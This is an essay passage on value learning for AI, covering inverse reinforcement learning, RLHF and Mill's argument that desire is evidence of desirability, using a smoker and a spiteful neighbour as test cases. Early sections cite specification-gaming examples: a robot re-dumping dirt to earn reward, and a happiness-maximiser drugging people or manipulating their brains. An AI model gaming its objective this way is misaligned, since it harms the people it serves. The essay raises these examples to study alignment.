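# Whether observed human choices can ground value learning for AI, given that people desire harmful things

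## What it means to learn values from choices

Value learning is an approach to building AI in which a system infers its objective from evidence about people, whereas programmers ordinarily specify the objective in advance. The evidence is mostly behaviour, such as what people buy, how they drive, and which of two answers they pick. Economists have long used a similar idea, revealed preference, which infers people's preferences from their choices. But people also choose things that harm them, and some choose things in order to harm others. A designer who takes values from choices must therefore explain why the things people choose are worth promoting.

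Two cases show the difficulty of learning values from choices. A man buys a packet of cigarettes every day but sincerely says he wants to stop. A woman resents the family next door, who have opened a bakery, and pays a lawyer to contest their licence. She has nothing to gain except the sight of them failing. She knows the facts, isn't acting on impulse, and, unlike the man, spends her money in line with what she says she wants.

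### Why designers do not just write the objective down

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people define an objective and the machine finds actions that achieve it. This works for chess, but Russell argues that it fails outside the laboratory, because people can seldom state what they want completely and correctly, and a capable machine will pursue whatever they did state.

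The worry about giving a machine the wrong purpose goes back at least to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, whose 1960 warning opens *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). The paper repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so its best strategy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, indefinitely. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) gives a grimmer example, in which an instruction to eliminate cancerous cells without harming the patient does not rule out kidnapping other people as test subjects.

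Adding prohibitions to a machine with the wrong goal blocks some ways of pursuing that goal but doesn't change it. Soares considers an old proposal to have a machine maximise outward signs of human happiness. Such a machine would do best by mass-producing cheap animatronic dolls. If its designers required real humans, it would drug them, and if they also forbade drugs, it would manipulate the pleasure centres of their brains. The machine could also understand what its designers meant without acting on it, just as people know that sex evolved for reproduction and still use contraceptives.

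Soares explains his alternative by analogy with image recognition. Nobody can write down a rule that picks out cats in a video, but programmers can train a system on examples until it recognises them. Value learning is an attempt to apply the same indirect method to outcomes.

### Russell's three principles

Russell set out the best-known version in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, as three principles for beneficial machines. The first is that the machine's only objective is "to maximize the realization of human preferences". The second is that the machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are. The third is that the "ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour".

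The second principle is there for safety, as a toy example reported in Quanta Magazine shows. Robbie the robot is deciding whether to book Harriet an expensive hotel room. It estimates the room's value to her at between −40 and +60, with an average of +10, while doing nothing has a value of 0. If Robbie asks first, Harriet will veto the room whenever its value to her is below zero, so the negative outcomes are replaced by 0. (If every value in the range is equally likely, the average rises from 10 to 18.) Robbie therefore does better by leaving the decision to her, and the same reasoning gives an uncertain machine a reason to let people switch it off. The argument assumes that Harriet vetoes rooms that are bad for her, and asking her helps less if she tends to accept rooms she will regret.

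The third principle matters most here. By itself, it only specifies where the information comes from, but combined with the first, it means the machine promotes whatever preferences the behaviour indicates. Russell lists "the preferences of evil individuals" among the open research problems, though he told Quanta Magazine his gut feeling was that programmers could successfully down-weight harmful preferences. He may be right, but a programmer who does this needs some standard for calling a preference harmful, and the three principles do not supply one.

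### From behaviour to a reward function

A reward function assigns a number to each outcome or action, and it represents what an agent is trying to achieve. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning, as Ng and Russell (2000) posed it in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The algorithm takes a record of situations and what someone did in each, then looks for a reward function under which those actions would have been the right ones. Abbeel and Ng point out in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it is hard to write down exactly how a driver should trade one consideration against another, but a good driver can demonstrate it. Their algorithm treats the driver as maximising a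 weighted sum of known features of the situation.

Nobody acts optimally all the time, so most versions allow for noise. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the usual assumption, Boltzmann rationality. The probability of a choice grows exponentially with its value to the chooser:

$$P(c) \propto \exp(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)])$$

Here $U(c)$ is the value, or utility, of choice $c$, and $\mathbb{E}$ marks an expected value. $\beta$ measures how reliably the person chooses the best option. When it is zero the choices are random, and when it is large the person almost always takes the best option. If the smoker buys cigarettes on 99 days out of 100 and $\beta$ is set to 1, the inferred value of buying is about 4.6 units higher for him than that of not buying (the natural logarithm of 99), and this calculation does not include his wish to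 stop.

The robot's fixed aim should be to get the human what the human's reward function scores highly, not to adopt that function as its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns from people's behaviour in the morning that they want coffee. Nobody wants the robot to want coffee itself. They also object that a person who simply does a task efficiently is a poor teacher. In their cooperative version, which Russell now calls an assistance game, both the human and the robot are rewarded according to the human's reward function, but only the human knows what it is, so the human has reason to explain and the robot has reason to ask.

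How much it matters that the inference is correct depends on what the machine does with the result. Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* distinguishes imitation, which can at best match human performance, from learning what people care about in order to pursue it better than they do. A machine that imitated the smoker would buy cigarettes about as often as he does, while one that maximised the reward inferred from his purchases would make sure he never ran out. Shah argues that to do better than people at getting what they want, the machine needs a good model of their mistakes. Such a bias model is an assumption about how a person's choices depart from what would best serve their preferences. Behaviour alone does not show which bias model is correct, since many reward functions fit the same record.

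Reinforcement learning from human feedback replaces the record of behaviour with a stream of judgements. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game. The contractors said which clip was better, taking three to five seconds over the average pair. A neural network then learned to give each clip a score $r$ so that score differences predicted the answers:

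$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

When two clips have equal scores, the model predicts an even split, and when one leads by one unit, it predicts that the contractor will pick that clip about 73% of the time. Chess ratings turn results into numbers in much the same way. While the network learned to score clips, ordinary reinforcement learning trained the robot to score well. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach it a backflip, a task for which it was unclear how to write a reward function by hand. The model also assumed that one answer in ten was random. This assumption is also a bias model, but a very simple one, because it covers slips but not errors that all run in one direction.

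Language models are also trained on human choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers train a model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences between its answers and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against that reward model. This method is now one part of a longer training process, in which models also learn from tasks with checkable answers and other AI systems supply some of the preference judgements.

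### How a comparison differs from an everyday choice

The smoker pays for his cigarettes and lives with the effects of smoking them, but Christiano's contractors were not affected by their choices. They read a one- or two-sentence description of a task and compared hundreds or thousands of clips. Annotators who compare a language model's answers work under detailed instructions, and Lambert considers it an open question whether they follow those instructions or their own values. Format also matters because a rating scores one answer on its own, say from 1 to 5, while a comparison only ranks the answers, so the winner may be a bad answer that was paired with a worse one.

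Annotators also have to answer even when they have no view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, borrow the term "non-attitude" from opinion research for a response with no opinion behind it, such as a rating of a routine greeting. They accept that many judgements rest on stable preferences, especially when one answer is clearly better. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) goes further and treats such judgements as survey measurements, shaped partly by the interface that collects them.

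A comparison is therefore closer to a stated preference, which is inferred from what people say they want, than to a revealed one. The advantage is that the smoker, asked to compare two answers about smoking, might well pick the one that would help him quit. The drawback is that he gives up nothing by picking it. Feedback from ordinary users, who press a thumbs-up button or choose between two replies to their own question, falls in between, because they came for the answer and will use it.

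### Three inferences

The phrase "what people want" conflates several things. A choice is the act of taking one of the available options. A desire is a state of mind that may never lead to an act, and one person can have conflicting desires, as when a smoker wants a cigarette but also wants to quit. A preference ranks one thing above another. What is good for the chooser is whatever makes the chooser's life go better. What ought to be done depends on everyone affected and on any relevant rights or duties. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, uses theft to distinguish what is good for the chooser from what ought to be done, since stealing may be in someone's interest even though they are not entitled to steal.

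A machine that begins with choices and ends with an objective has to get across all of these, and that takes three inferences.

To infer preferences from choices, a machine must assume that a choice reflects how the person ranks the options. Habit, error and inexperience can all make that assumption wrong. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a film viewer who tries a range of genres before discovering a taste for thrillers. A recommender that treated the early choices as settled preferences would misjudge the viewer's taste.

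**From preference to the chooser's good.** Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, give two reasons why what people prefer can differ from what is good for them. People's preferences are not always about their own interests, and even when they are, false beliefs can lead people to prefer what is worse for them. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) asks whether the person had meaningful options, understood the consequences and could refuse. The woman with the lawyer meets all of these conditions, but her willingness to pay doesn't show whether her life goes better when the bakery closes.

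Even if the closure would be good for her, it would be bad for the family, and somebody has to decide how the AI should weigh the two, or whether her enjoyment counts at all. Collecting more data does not avoid that decision. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that pooling many evaluators' comparisons does not recover a neutral "human preference". It produces a single score, and the way the designers sampled and fitted the judgements determines how much each person's views count. Gabriel objects more generally that what people choose is a fact about them and they could be mistaken, so "AI cannot be made ethical just by learning from people's existing choices."

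Learning from human feedback still involves these steps, even though the annotator says directly which answer is better. The annotator takes them in a few seconds, before choosing, and doesn't record how.

### Preference as evidence and preference as the standard

How the second inference works depends on what one thinks a good life consists of. On the constitutive view, a thing is good because it is preferred. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* argues for a version of this view about a person's own welfare. On the evidential view, preferences are fallible signs of what is good, which consists in something else, perhaps health or happiness. Hausman and McPherson think welfare economics needs only the evidential view. They argue that when people are concerned with their own interests and judge them reasonably well, their preferences reliably indicate what is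 good for them, whichever theory of welfare is right. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, replies that someone still has to show that preferences are reliable enough.

On the evidential view, a harmful desire, meaning one whose satisfaction would harm the person who has it or someone else, is misleading evidence. A few errors of this kind do not make choices useless as evidence, and if the errors were random, a large sample would average them out. But smokers err in the same direction, so a million purchase records would only make the machine more confident in the mistake. To correct it, the machine needs a way to recognise the error that does not come from the purchases.

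The constitutive view has the opposite problem. In its simplest form, preferring the cigarette makes it good for the smoker, so he cannot be wrong about whether it is. Its defenders therefore appeal to informed preference, which is what a person would prefer if they had the relevant facts and reasoned well. This helps with the smoker, whose considered wish to stop is plausibly an informed preference. It helps much less with the woman and the bakery. Gabriel cites Hume's view that full information and sound reasoning about means are compatible with any end, including harm to others. Someone who holds the constitutive view only about welfare can accept that the closure would be good for her but object to the third inference on the family's behalf. Someone who holds it about value in general has to give her satisfaction some value and hope that the family's preferences outweigh it.

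Cameras and sales records capture what the smoker bought, but not what he would choose if he were fully informed. A designer who thinks informed preferences make things good can therefore use actual choices only as evidence of those preferences, and still faces Sarch's question about how reliable that evidence is.

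## Mill's argument that desire is evidence of desirability

The best-known argument that desires are evidence of what is good appears in one paragraph in chapter 4 of the philosopher John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1863). Mill wanted to show that happiness is the only thing worth having for its own sake, and he argued for this from what people in fact desire. The paragraph has a bad reputation. Sayre-McCord (2001), in *Mill's “Proof” of the Principle of Utility*, begins a defence of it by asking how many serious mistakes a brilliant philosopher can make in a single paragraph. But anyone who infers values from choices needs some version of Mill's central step from what people want to what is worth wanting.

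### The argument of chapter 4

Mill asks how anyone could support a claim about ultimate ends, meaning things worth pursuing for their own sake. Medicine is good because it restores health, and health is good because sick people suffer, but these reasons must eventually rest on a claim that no further reason supports. The reasons for factual beliefs also end somewhere, in what people see, hear and feel. Mill asks which faculty could support claims about ends in the same way.

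Mill argues that the fact that people desire a thing is "the sole evidence it is possible to produce" that it is desirable. He compares this to sight and hearing, where the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, and the only proof that a sound is audible is that they hear it. He holds that everyone desires their own happiness, by which he means pleasure and freedom from pain. He concludes that each person's happiness is a good to that person, and that the general happiness is therefore a good to "the aggregate of all persons".

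So far happiness is only one good among possible others. To show that it is the only one, Mill has to establish that people desire nothing else for its own sake, although they plainly want money, fame and virtue. He replies that these begin as means to happiness and become parts of it. Money has no more appeal in itself than a heap of glittering pebbles, but people associate it so strongly with what it buys that some come to want owning it more than spending it. Owning it is then part of what makes them happy. Mill's argument relies on a strong psychological claim, that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are the same fact under two names. He asks readers to check this by observing themselves and other people.

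Mill doesn't approve of every desire people acquire in this way. The love of money, power or fame often makes a person "noxious" to everyone else, and he tolerates it only until it does more harm than good to the general happiness. This rule for harmful desires presupposes that the general happiness is what counts, so it can't help to establish that.

### Moore's objection and the evidential reply

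In the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore objected that "desirable" does not mean "able to be desired" in the way that "visible" means "able to be seen". It means worth desiring, just as "detestable" means what people ought to detest. So the fact that people desire a thing doesn't show that it is desirable, as the fact that they see it shows that it is visible. "Are not bad desires also possible?" Moore asks, and he points out that Mill himself writes of a "better and nobler object of desire", which would make little sense if desiring a thing were enough to make it good. Moore called Mill's mistake the naturalistic fallacy, by which he meant identifying goodness with some natural fact, in this case the fact that people desire something.

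Against anyone who defines "good" as "desired", the objection is decisive. A designer who simply declares that the most frequently chosen outcome is the most valuable one has made the same mistake, and the smoker's daily packet is a counterexample. But Mill's word was "evidence", and Sayre-McCord takes him at his word. When a rose looks red to me, I have a reason to believe that it is red, even though "red" doesn't mean "looks red to me" and the lighting may be odd. On this reading, desiring a thing is a way of seeing it as good. Orsi, in *Mill’s Proof and the Guise of the Good*, sets out the resulting argument:

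1. If someone desires a thing, it appears desirable to them.
2. How things appear is normally some evidence of how they are, although further evidence can overturn it.
3. So someone who desires a thing has some evidence that it is desirable.

This reading does not depend on the ending "-able". It also answers Moore's question directly, since bad desires are possible in the way that illusions are. One small difficulty is that Mill compares "desirable" with "visible" rather than with "red", and it would be odd to say that a thing we see *appears visible*. Orsi solves this by taking "visible" to mean "really there to be seen", so that both halves of the comparison go from appearance to reality.

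The first premise has some basis in Mill. He writes that thinking of an object as desirable is the same as thinking of it as pleasant, and he also equates finding a thing pleasant with desiring it. Together, these claims imply that desiring an object always involves thinking of it as desirable. But in later notes to his father's book on psychology, Mill added that desire includes a push towards action as well as an idea of pleasure. Orsi therefore attributes to him only the weaker claim that whoever desires a thing for its own sake also thinks of it as desirable.

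Other defenders of Mill have taken him to argue that nobody can have a duty to desire what they are unable to desire, that people can desire only happiness, and that happiness is therefore the only candidate for what they ought to desire. Sayre-McCord objects that ruling out the alternatives gives Mill no positive reason to think happiness good. The evidential reading is the better defence because it does supply such a reason.

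Orsi concedes that this defence does not support Mill's claim that desire is the "sole" evidence of desirability. He asks whether, if nobody were averse to destroying trees for fun, there could be no other evidence that doing so is undesirable.

### Millgram's reading of the proof

Millgram (2000), in *Mill's Proof of the Principle of Utility*, thinks Mill's proof is deductively valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are, but he still rejects the argument. Mill uses "happiness", "pleasure" and "what people desire for its own sake" as names for the same thing. He also assumes instrumentalism, the view that all reasoning about what to do consists in finding means to ends. People can explain why they want something by naming a further end that it serves. When they reach their last end, they have no further end to name, so "desirable" can only mean "desired". Millgram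 compares this to a pilot who reports that the target is visible and means only that he sees it.

On this reading, the inference from "people desire their happiness" to "their happiness is desirable" is valid only because the conclusion restates the premise. Millgram thinks Mill knew this, since Mill held in his *System of Logic* that an argument whose conclusion adds nothing to its premises isn't a proof, and he opens chapter 4 of *Utilitarianism* by warning that ultimate ends can't be proved in the ordinary sense.

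Millgram applies a test from chapter 2 to the general happiness: the better of two options is the one preferred by most people who have experienced both. On his reading, "all persons" includes people who are not yet born. Mill expected that education and institutions would one day bring everyone up to care about the happiness of all, and that these future people would eventually outnumber everybody who had lived before. Their preference would make the general happiness desirable even for someone today who doesn't care about it. Millgram accepts the odd consequence that an asteroid could make utilitarianism false by ending history too early. He rejects Mill's forecast because large-scale ideological indoctrination failed in the twentieth century. Sayre-McCord objects that such an argument only predicts that people will accept the principle and gives them no reason to accept it.

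Millgram's main criticism is that the two halves of the proof have incompatible requirements. The inference from "desired" to "desirable" works only if nothing can be said for a final desire except that somebody has it, but the appeal to experienced judges works only if it also matters that better-placed people want something else. Anyone who gives a reason for deferring to those people is reasoning about what to want, which instrumentalism rules out. Millgram extends the criticism to modern theories that replace actual desires with informed ones.

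A designer who corrects the smoker's purchases by looking at what experienced people prefer also needs a reason to trust the correction, and that reason can't come from more purchase records. If desire is evidence of desirability, the reason could be that experienced people's preferences are better evidence. Mill, as Millgram reads him, can't say this, because he treats the experienced judges as infallible, with their preferences making something desirable in the way that a court's verdict makes someone legally guilty.

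### From each person's happiness to everyone's

Henry Sidgwick, a later utilitarian, saw a gap in Mill's step from each person's happiness to the general happiness. Even if actual desires show what is desirable, many separate desires, each for a different person's happiness, do not add up to a desire for the happiness of all. Perhaps nobody has that desire, and a crowd has no desires beyond those of its members. Millgram compares this to a pay rise, which may be good for each of Boeing's workers without being good for Boeing. In a letter of 1868, Mill explained that he had meant only that if A's happiness is a good, and B's is a good, then their sum must be a good. This is more plausible, but it replaces "a good to A" with "a good" without further argument.

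Sayre-McCord tries to supply the argument by asking what appears good to someone who desires something. A person who wants a slice of cake may see the cake as good, or may see *their getting the cake* as good. If my happiness appears good to me simply because it is happiness, I am already committed to thinking that yours is good too, but not if it appears good because it is mine. Sayre-McCord believes Mill assumed that people see their happiness in the first way, and he admits that one might doubt whether everybody does. He also finds it hard to see why Mill thought the evidence would show that people desire things only insofar as they find them pleasant. His article is subtitled "A More than Half-Hearted Defense", and his doubts about these psychological claims are the main reason he does not defend Mill fully.

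Mill's argument faces another problem even if the repair succeeds. The woman who wants the neighbours' bakery to close would feel *Schadenfreude*, or pleasure in someone else's misfortune, if it did. If her happiness is good, and whatever brings about something good is good as a means, then the closure is good too. *The Schadenfreude Objection to Geoffrey Sayre-McCord's Defense of Mill's Principle of Utility* argues that Mill can avoid this conclusion only by denying that the means to something good are themselves good. He could then still prove that happiness is a good, but his theory could no longer tell anyone what to do. That may be too pessimistic, since a utilitarian can call the closure good as a means to her pleasure, bad as a means to the family's misery, and bad on balance. But this reply weighs the family's happiness against hers, so it needs the step that Sidgwick questioned.

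Orsi remarks in a note that, in his argument, a desire is evidence only for the person who has it. If your desire for your own happiness gave me evidence that your happiness is desirable, Mill would not have needed a separate step to the general happiness. A system that learns from people's behaviour is always an onlooker, so it needs the extra premise that how a thing appears to the person who desires it, such as a smoker, is evidence for others too. People accept a similar premise whenever they believe an eyewitness, so it isn't far-fetched, but they also ask whether the witness was in a position to see.

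### Which choices Mill counted

Mill thought some people are better placed than others to judge pleasures. In chapter 2 of *Utilitarianism*, he answers the charge that a theory which values only pleasure is fit for pigs by arguing that some pleasures are better in kind than others. By his test, one pleasure is better than another if all or almost all of the people who have experienced both decidedly prefer it, apart from any feeling that they ought to. When these judges disagree, the majority decides, and Mill allows no appeal. If the pig and the fool disagree with Socrates, it is because "they only know their own side of the question."

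Mill acknowledges an obvious objection, that people who know both pleasures often choose the worse one, and attributes such choices to "infirmity of character". People choose the nearer good although they know it is less valuable, and they ruin their health with indulgences while knowing that health matters more. The man with the cigarettes fits this description. For Mill, then, a person can choose one thing while preferring another. Millgram notes that Mill calls the weak-willed choice an "election" and uses "preference" for a considered comparison of two things, whereas economists now use "preference" for something much closer to Mill's election. What economists call revealed preference is therefore largely something Mill did not count as preference.

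Mill also excludes people who can no longer enjoy the better pleasure. He writes that the capacity for nobler feelings is "a very tender plant", and that in most young people it soon dies if their work and company give them no chance to exercise it. They then take up inferior pleasures because they can get no others or can no longer enjoy any others. Mill denies that such people have deliberately preferred the inferior pleasure, so their choices reflect their circumstances and are weak evidence of which pleasure is better.

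Chapter 4 adds habit to the list. Mill distinguishes desire from will, the active state that carries a person into action. Will grows out of desire but can separate from it. People then continue from habit what they once did for a reason, and may even come to desire a thing only because they are used to pursuing it. Sometimes the habit runs against their deliberate preference, as with people who have "contracted habits of vicious or hurtful indulgence". Mill concludes that what results from habit "affords no presumption of being intrinsically good". The word "presumption" fits the evidential reading rather well, because evidence can create a presumption and further facts can cancel it. Mill still wanted people to make a habit of virtue, because others can then rely on them, but he counted this as a reason to value the habit as a means, not as evidence that virtue is good in itself.

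### What a learner built on Mill's rules would accept

A value learner that followed these rules would discard most of what today's systems collect. It would accept a choice between two options as evidence only under the following conditions:

- The person has experienced both options and is still able to enjoy both.
- They took the option they thought better, and were not giving in to the nearer one.
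- They were not acting from habit.
- They were comparing the two experiences for their own sake, without regard to duty or to later consequences.

Mill's learner would then go by the majority of the remaining choices, which can reverse the result. Suppose 1,000 people choose between a familiar pastime and an unfamiliar one. Of these, 900 have tried only the familiar one, and all of them pick it. The other 100 have tried both, and 80 of them pick the unfamiliar one. The full record contains 920 choices for the familiar pastime and 80 for the unfamiliar one. From this record, a Boltzmann model with β set to 1 would assign the familiar pastime about 2.4 more units of value (the natural logarithm of 920/80). Mill's learner would use only the choices of the 100 people who had tried both, and would assign the unfamiliar pastime about 1.4 more units (the natural logarithm of 80/20).

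The smoker's purchases fail Mill's rules on two counts, since he buys out of habit and against his own judgement. The purchases don't record that judgement, so to recognise that he was giving in to temptation, the learner has to know what he thought better at the time. The most direct way to find out is to ask him. Mill's rules therefore give a designer reason to rely less on revealed preferences and more on stated ones.

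The annotators who train current models would not qualify as Mill's judges either, because his test requires judges to have experienced the pleasures they compare. Christiano's contractors judged which video clip showed a task done better. A person who had used two versions of an AI assistant for a month each would be closer to what Mill had in mind.

The woman with the lawyer is harder to exclude. She isn't giving in to temptation or acting from habit, and she may well have known both good and bad terms with her neighbours. Mill's tests concern the quality of a pleasure, apart from what he calls its "moral attributes" and its consequences, so to count her desire as harmful he has to bring in the family's happiness.

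The condition about lost capacity is the easiest to abuse. Mill doubts whether anyone who remained equally open to both kinds of pleasure "ever knowingly and calmly preferred the lower". If someone appears to do so, a defender can always reply that they must have lost the capacity for the higher kind. Boone (2025) applies the rule to himself in *Desire as a Way of Knowing What Is Good*. He much prefers ice cream to opera, and he accepts on Mill's behalf that this only shows he has never experienced the pleasure of opera. That may be true, but then it is hard to see what anyone could say in favour of ice cream that would count. Millgram cites a passage in the *System of Logic* where Mill himself condemns similar reasoning in moralists, who argue in a circle when they explain away everyone who departs from their standard by calling those people's perceptions unhealthy.

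Millgram therefore thinks that Mill should require only experience of both options, and he dismisses as a slip the one place where Mill also asks that judges have habits of self-observation. A designer must also decide whether to require more than experience. Records can sometimes show whether a person has tried both options, but the smoker would qualify because he has tried both smoking and not smoking. A stricter rule could exclude him, but whoever wrote it would need a prior view of what good judgement looks like.

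### Desire as an appearance of the good

The first premise of Orsi's argument is that whatever people desire appears good to them in some way. Philosophers now call this view the guise of the good. Orsi traces it back at least to Aristotle and credits Thomas Aquinas with the standard formulation. Gregory distinguishes it from a similar view, the guise of reasons, which holds that people desire to do only what they believe they have reason to do.

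A smoker can want a cigarette while believing he would be better off without it, so desiring a thing can't just be believing it good, as the simplest version of the view holds. In "The Authority of Desire" (1987), Dennis Stampe compared desire with perception. A stick half in water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight, and a cigarette can look good to someone who is sure it isn't. Graham Oddie and Sergio Tenenbaum have since developed related views, on which desires are, or involve, appearances of value that can conflict with a person's considered judgement and sometimes override it. Oddie treats desires as something like data about values that exist independently of us, while Tenenbaum thinks desire by its nature aims at the good, much as belief aims at truth.

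Unlike most interpreters, Boone takes Mill's comparison with the senses literally. He argues that desire is the human faculty of moral perception, "or something very similar". According to Boone, Roger Crisp thinks that people recognise goodness through a sensitivity distinct from desire, and David Raphael thinks that desire is only the experience of having a preference and gives no evidence of any moral fact. Boone replies that Mill explicitly asks by what faculty we know ultimate ends, then discusses desire, and so presumably meant desire to be the answer. He finds a similar thought in Boethius, the late Roman philosopher who described the mind as dreaming of true happiness while its sight is clouded. On this view, desire is like an eye looking for the light switch in a dark room. Though it doesn't provide the light, it gives some idea of what to look for.

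On Boone's reading of Mill, the senses give us many basic facts, but desire gives us only one first principle, that happiness is good. So the smoker's craving is at most a sign that he expects to enjoy the cigarette, and his purchases don't show whether smoking makes his life happier. Boone grants that Mill left the idea undeveloped, and that someone would still have to explain which faculties are sources of knowledge and how they work.

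That explanation matters because people trust their eyes partly because they can check what they see without relying on eyesight, for example by running a hand along the stick to feel whether it is bent. If desire is the sole evidence of what is good, the only check on a desire is another desire. Boone accepts this, and compares someone who realises that a selfish desire is wrong because it would reduce overall happiness to a person taking a second, closer look with the same eyes. But a second look helps only if the first was too hasty, and a colour-blind person who looks again will make the same mistake.

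Disappointment might serve as an independent check on desire. Millgram observes that people can be disappointed by getting what they wanted, and that Mill's phrase "finding a thing pleasant" covers both expecting pleasure and actually getting it. A learner could compare expected pleasure with actual pleasure and trust a person's desires less in areas where they often lead to disappointment. This is sensible, but it assumes that a desire is accurate when its object turns out to be pleasant. Someone who doubts that pleasure is the only good will want an argument for that assumption, and Mill's argument starts from desire, which the check was supposed to test.

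### Desiring the bad

The hardest cases for the guise of the good are desires for things the person thinks are terrible. Hawkins's *Desiring the Bad under the Guise of the Good* discusses an example from the philosopher Gary Watson. An exhausted mother is bathing a baby who will not stop crying, and she briefly wants to drown it. She never believes that drowning the baby would be good, and the thought disturbs her.

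Stampe's comparison with perception can describe the mother's state of mind. Drowning her baby briefly looks good to her, but she refuses to believe the appearance. Orsi's second premise, however, implies that she has some evidence, however slight, that the act is desirable. Most people would say that she has none. A defender might reply that she has a little evidence, but everything else she knows overwhelms it. It is more convincing to say that her exhaustion cancels the evidence altogether, as thick fog cancels a sighting. But this reply requires a list of the conditions that cancel evidence, and a desire does not itself show whether any of them are present.

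Michael Stocker's 1979 paper "Desiring the Bad" challenges the link between desire and perceived good in both directions. It describes cases of perversity, in which people are drawn to something because it is bad, and cases of depression and listlessness, in which people see clearly that something would be good but don't want it at all. A depressed man may know that an evening with friends would do him good and still feel no desire to go. This example doesn't refute the strict guise of the good, which claims only that whatever people desire appears good to them, not that they desire everything that appears good. But a machine that learns values from choices would infer from his empty calendar that he doesn't value company, even though he knows it would do him good.

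Velleman complained in 1992 that the agent in most philosophy of action is "a square", who does nothing intentionally without seeing some value in it. Real people in a self-destructive mood may want something because it will hurt them, and in a silly mood they may want to do something they think has no point. Hawkins takes an example of the silly kind from a children's book, in which a young badger likes to make her lunch "come out even" by finishing the sandwich, the pickle, the milk and the chocolate bar in the same number of bites. Hawkins finds it natural to say that the badger sees something good in this ritual, even though it would be absurd to say she believes it has worth.

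Philosophers disagree about how far this reply extends. *Is Satan a lover of the good?* (2000) argues that it implies Satan and people who hate themselves secretly admire goodness, when all they really love is success in what they do. Raz (2016), in *The Guise of the Bad*, answers that insofar as people can act under the guise of the bad at all, their doing so is compatible with the traditional thesis. Who is right may not matter much for whether desire is evidence of desirability. Suppose the woman with the lawyer wants the bakery to close because it will hurt the family. Either their suffering appears good to her, and the appearance is badly wrong, or it doesn't, and her desire contains no appearance of value to learn from.

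Velleman also objects that toddlers want many things, though it is doubtful whether they have the concept "good", and nobody can represent a thing as good without some such concept. Hawkins's theory responds to this objection. She borrows a model from research on infants, who show surprise when one solid object seems to pass through another, well before they can reason about objects. She suggests that feelings may have a similarly primitive structure. At some point a child begins to experience certain responses to things, such as reaching for a toy, as *fitting*. Hawkins calls such experiences "evaluative impressions" and thinks that the adult concept of goodness grows out of them. These impressions continue alongside adult judgement, so the exhausted mother can have an impression that she rejects.

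This is an attractive account of what desire is like, and it explains how people's desires can conflict with their beliefs about value. But it supports only the first premise of the evidential argument. Hawkins states that her subject is the psychology of evaluative thought and that she takes no position on value itself. Her account therefore leaves open whether a primitive feeling of fit is normally accurate, and the more primitive the feeling, the less obvious its accuracy is.

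Warren Quinn's 1993 essay "Putting Rationality in Its Place" tests a rival view of desire, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a simple, conservative theory. On this view, a desire is just a disposition to act, so Nora's desire for tea is just her disposition to get herself some. Quinn imagines a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he sees that is off. He doesn't want to hear music or the news, and he sees nothing good in a radio's being on. If desires were only dispositions, he would have a desire to turn on radios, and if desires give people reasons, he would have a reason to do it. Quinn thinks he has no reason. On the guise-of-the-good view, the disposition isn't enough because the act doesn't seem to him worth doing.

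The radio man therefore supports the guise of the good, because his case shows what an action looks like when the agent sees nothing good in it. In the notes to his father's book, Mill describes somewhat similar real cases: people at the edge of a precipice who feel a strong impulse to throw themselves off, and people so horrified by the idea of a crime that they commit it. He attributed these to a "fixed idea" that pulls a person towards what they fear. Orsi argues that such impulses bypass desire, so they are not exceptions to the view that desires present their objects as good.

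That defence creates a problem for anyone learning values from behaviour. A desire is evidence because its object appears good to the person who has it, and an observer can't see that appearance. Quinn's man and a man who loves music may both switch on every radio they pass. Inverse reinforcement learning could explain either man's behaviour by assigning a high reward to radios being on. A machine that maximised that reward would keep radios on for both men, though only the music lover would have any use for them.

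## Desires that harm the person who has them

Mill could set aside the smoker's purchases because the smoker thinks he should stop, but many people who choose what is bad for them don't think they should choose differently. Gabriel points out that people make choices that harm them for several reasons, and the reason affects how a value learner could respond.

Gabriel argues against AI that simply does what a person's behaviour shows they prefer, partly because people prefer things that harm them. He grants that this approach has practical advantages, since behaviour is easy to observe and the AI need not wait for instructions. But people reveal preferences only about choices they actually face, so their behaviour gives little guidance on rare situations such as emergencies. He also sees no clear reason why revealed preferences should have authority over an AI, when satisfying them is "a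 very weak proxy for something like happiness or autonomy". In addition to harmful preferences about their own lives, people have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious, and they learn to want less when they live in deprivation.

A choice that harms the person who makes it may misrepresent what they prefer, in which case a better model of the person's biases could in principle correct the inference. But if the choice reflects a real preference that is bad for the person, even a perfect inference would give the machine a harmful objective.

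### Where self-harming choices come from

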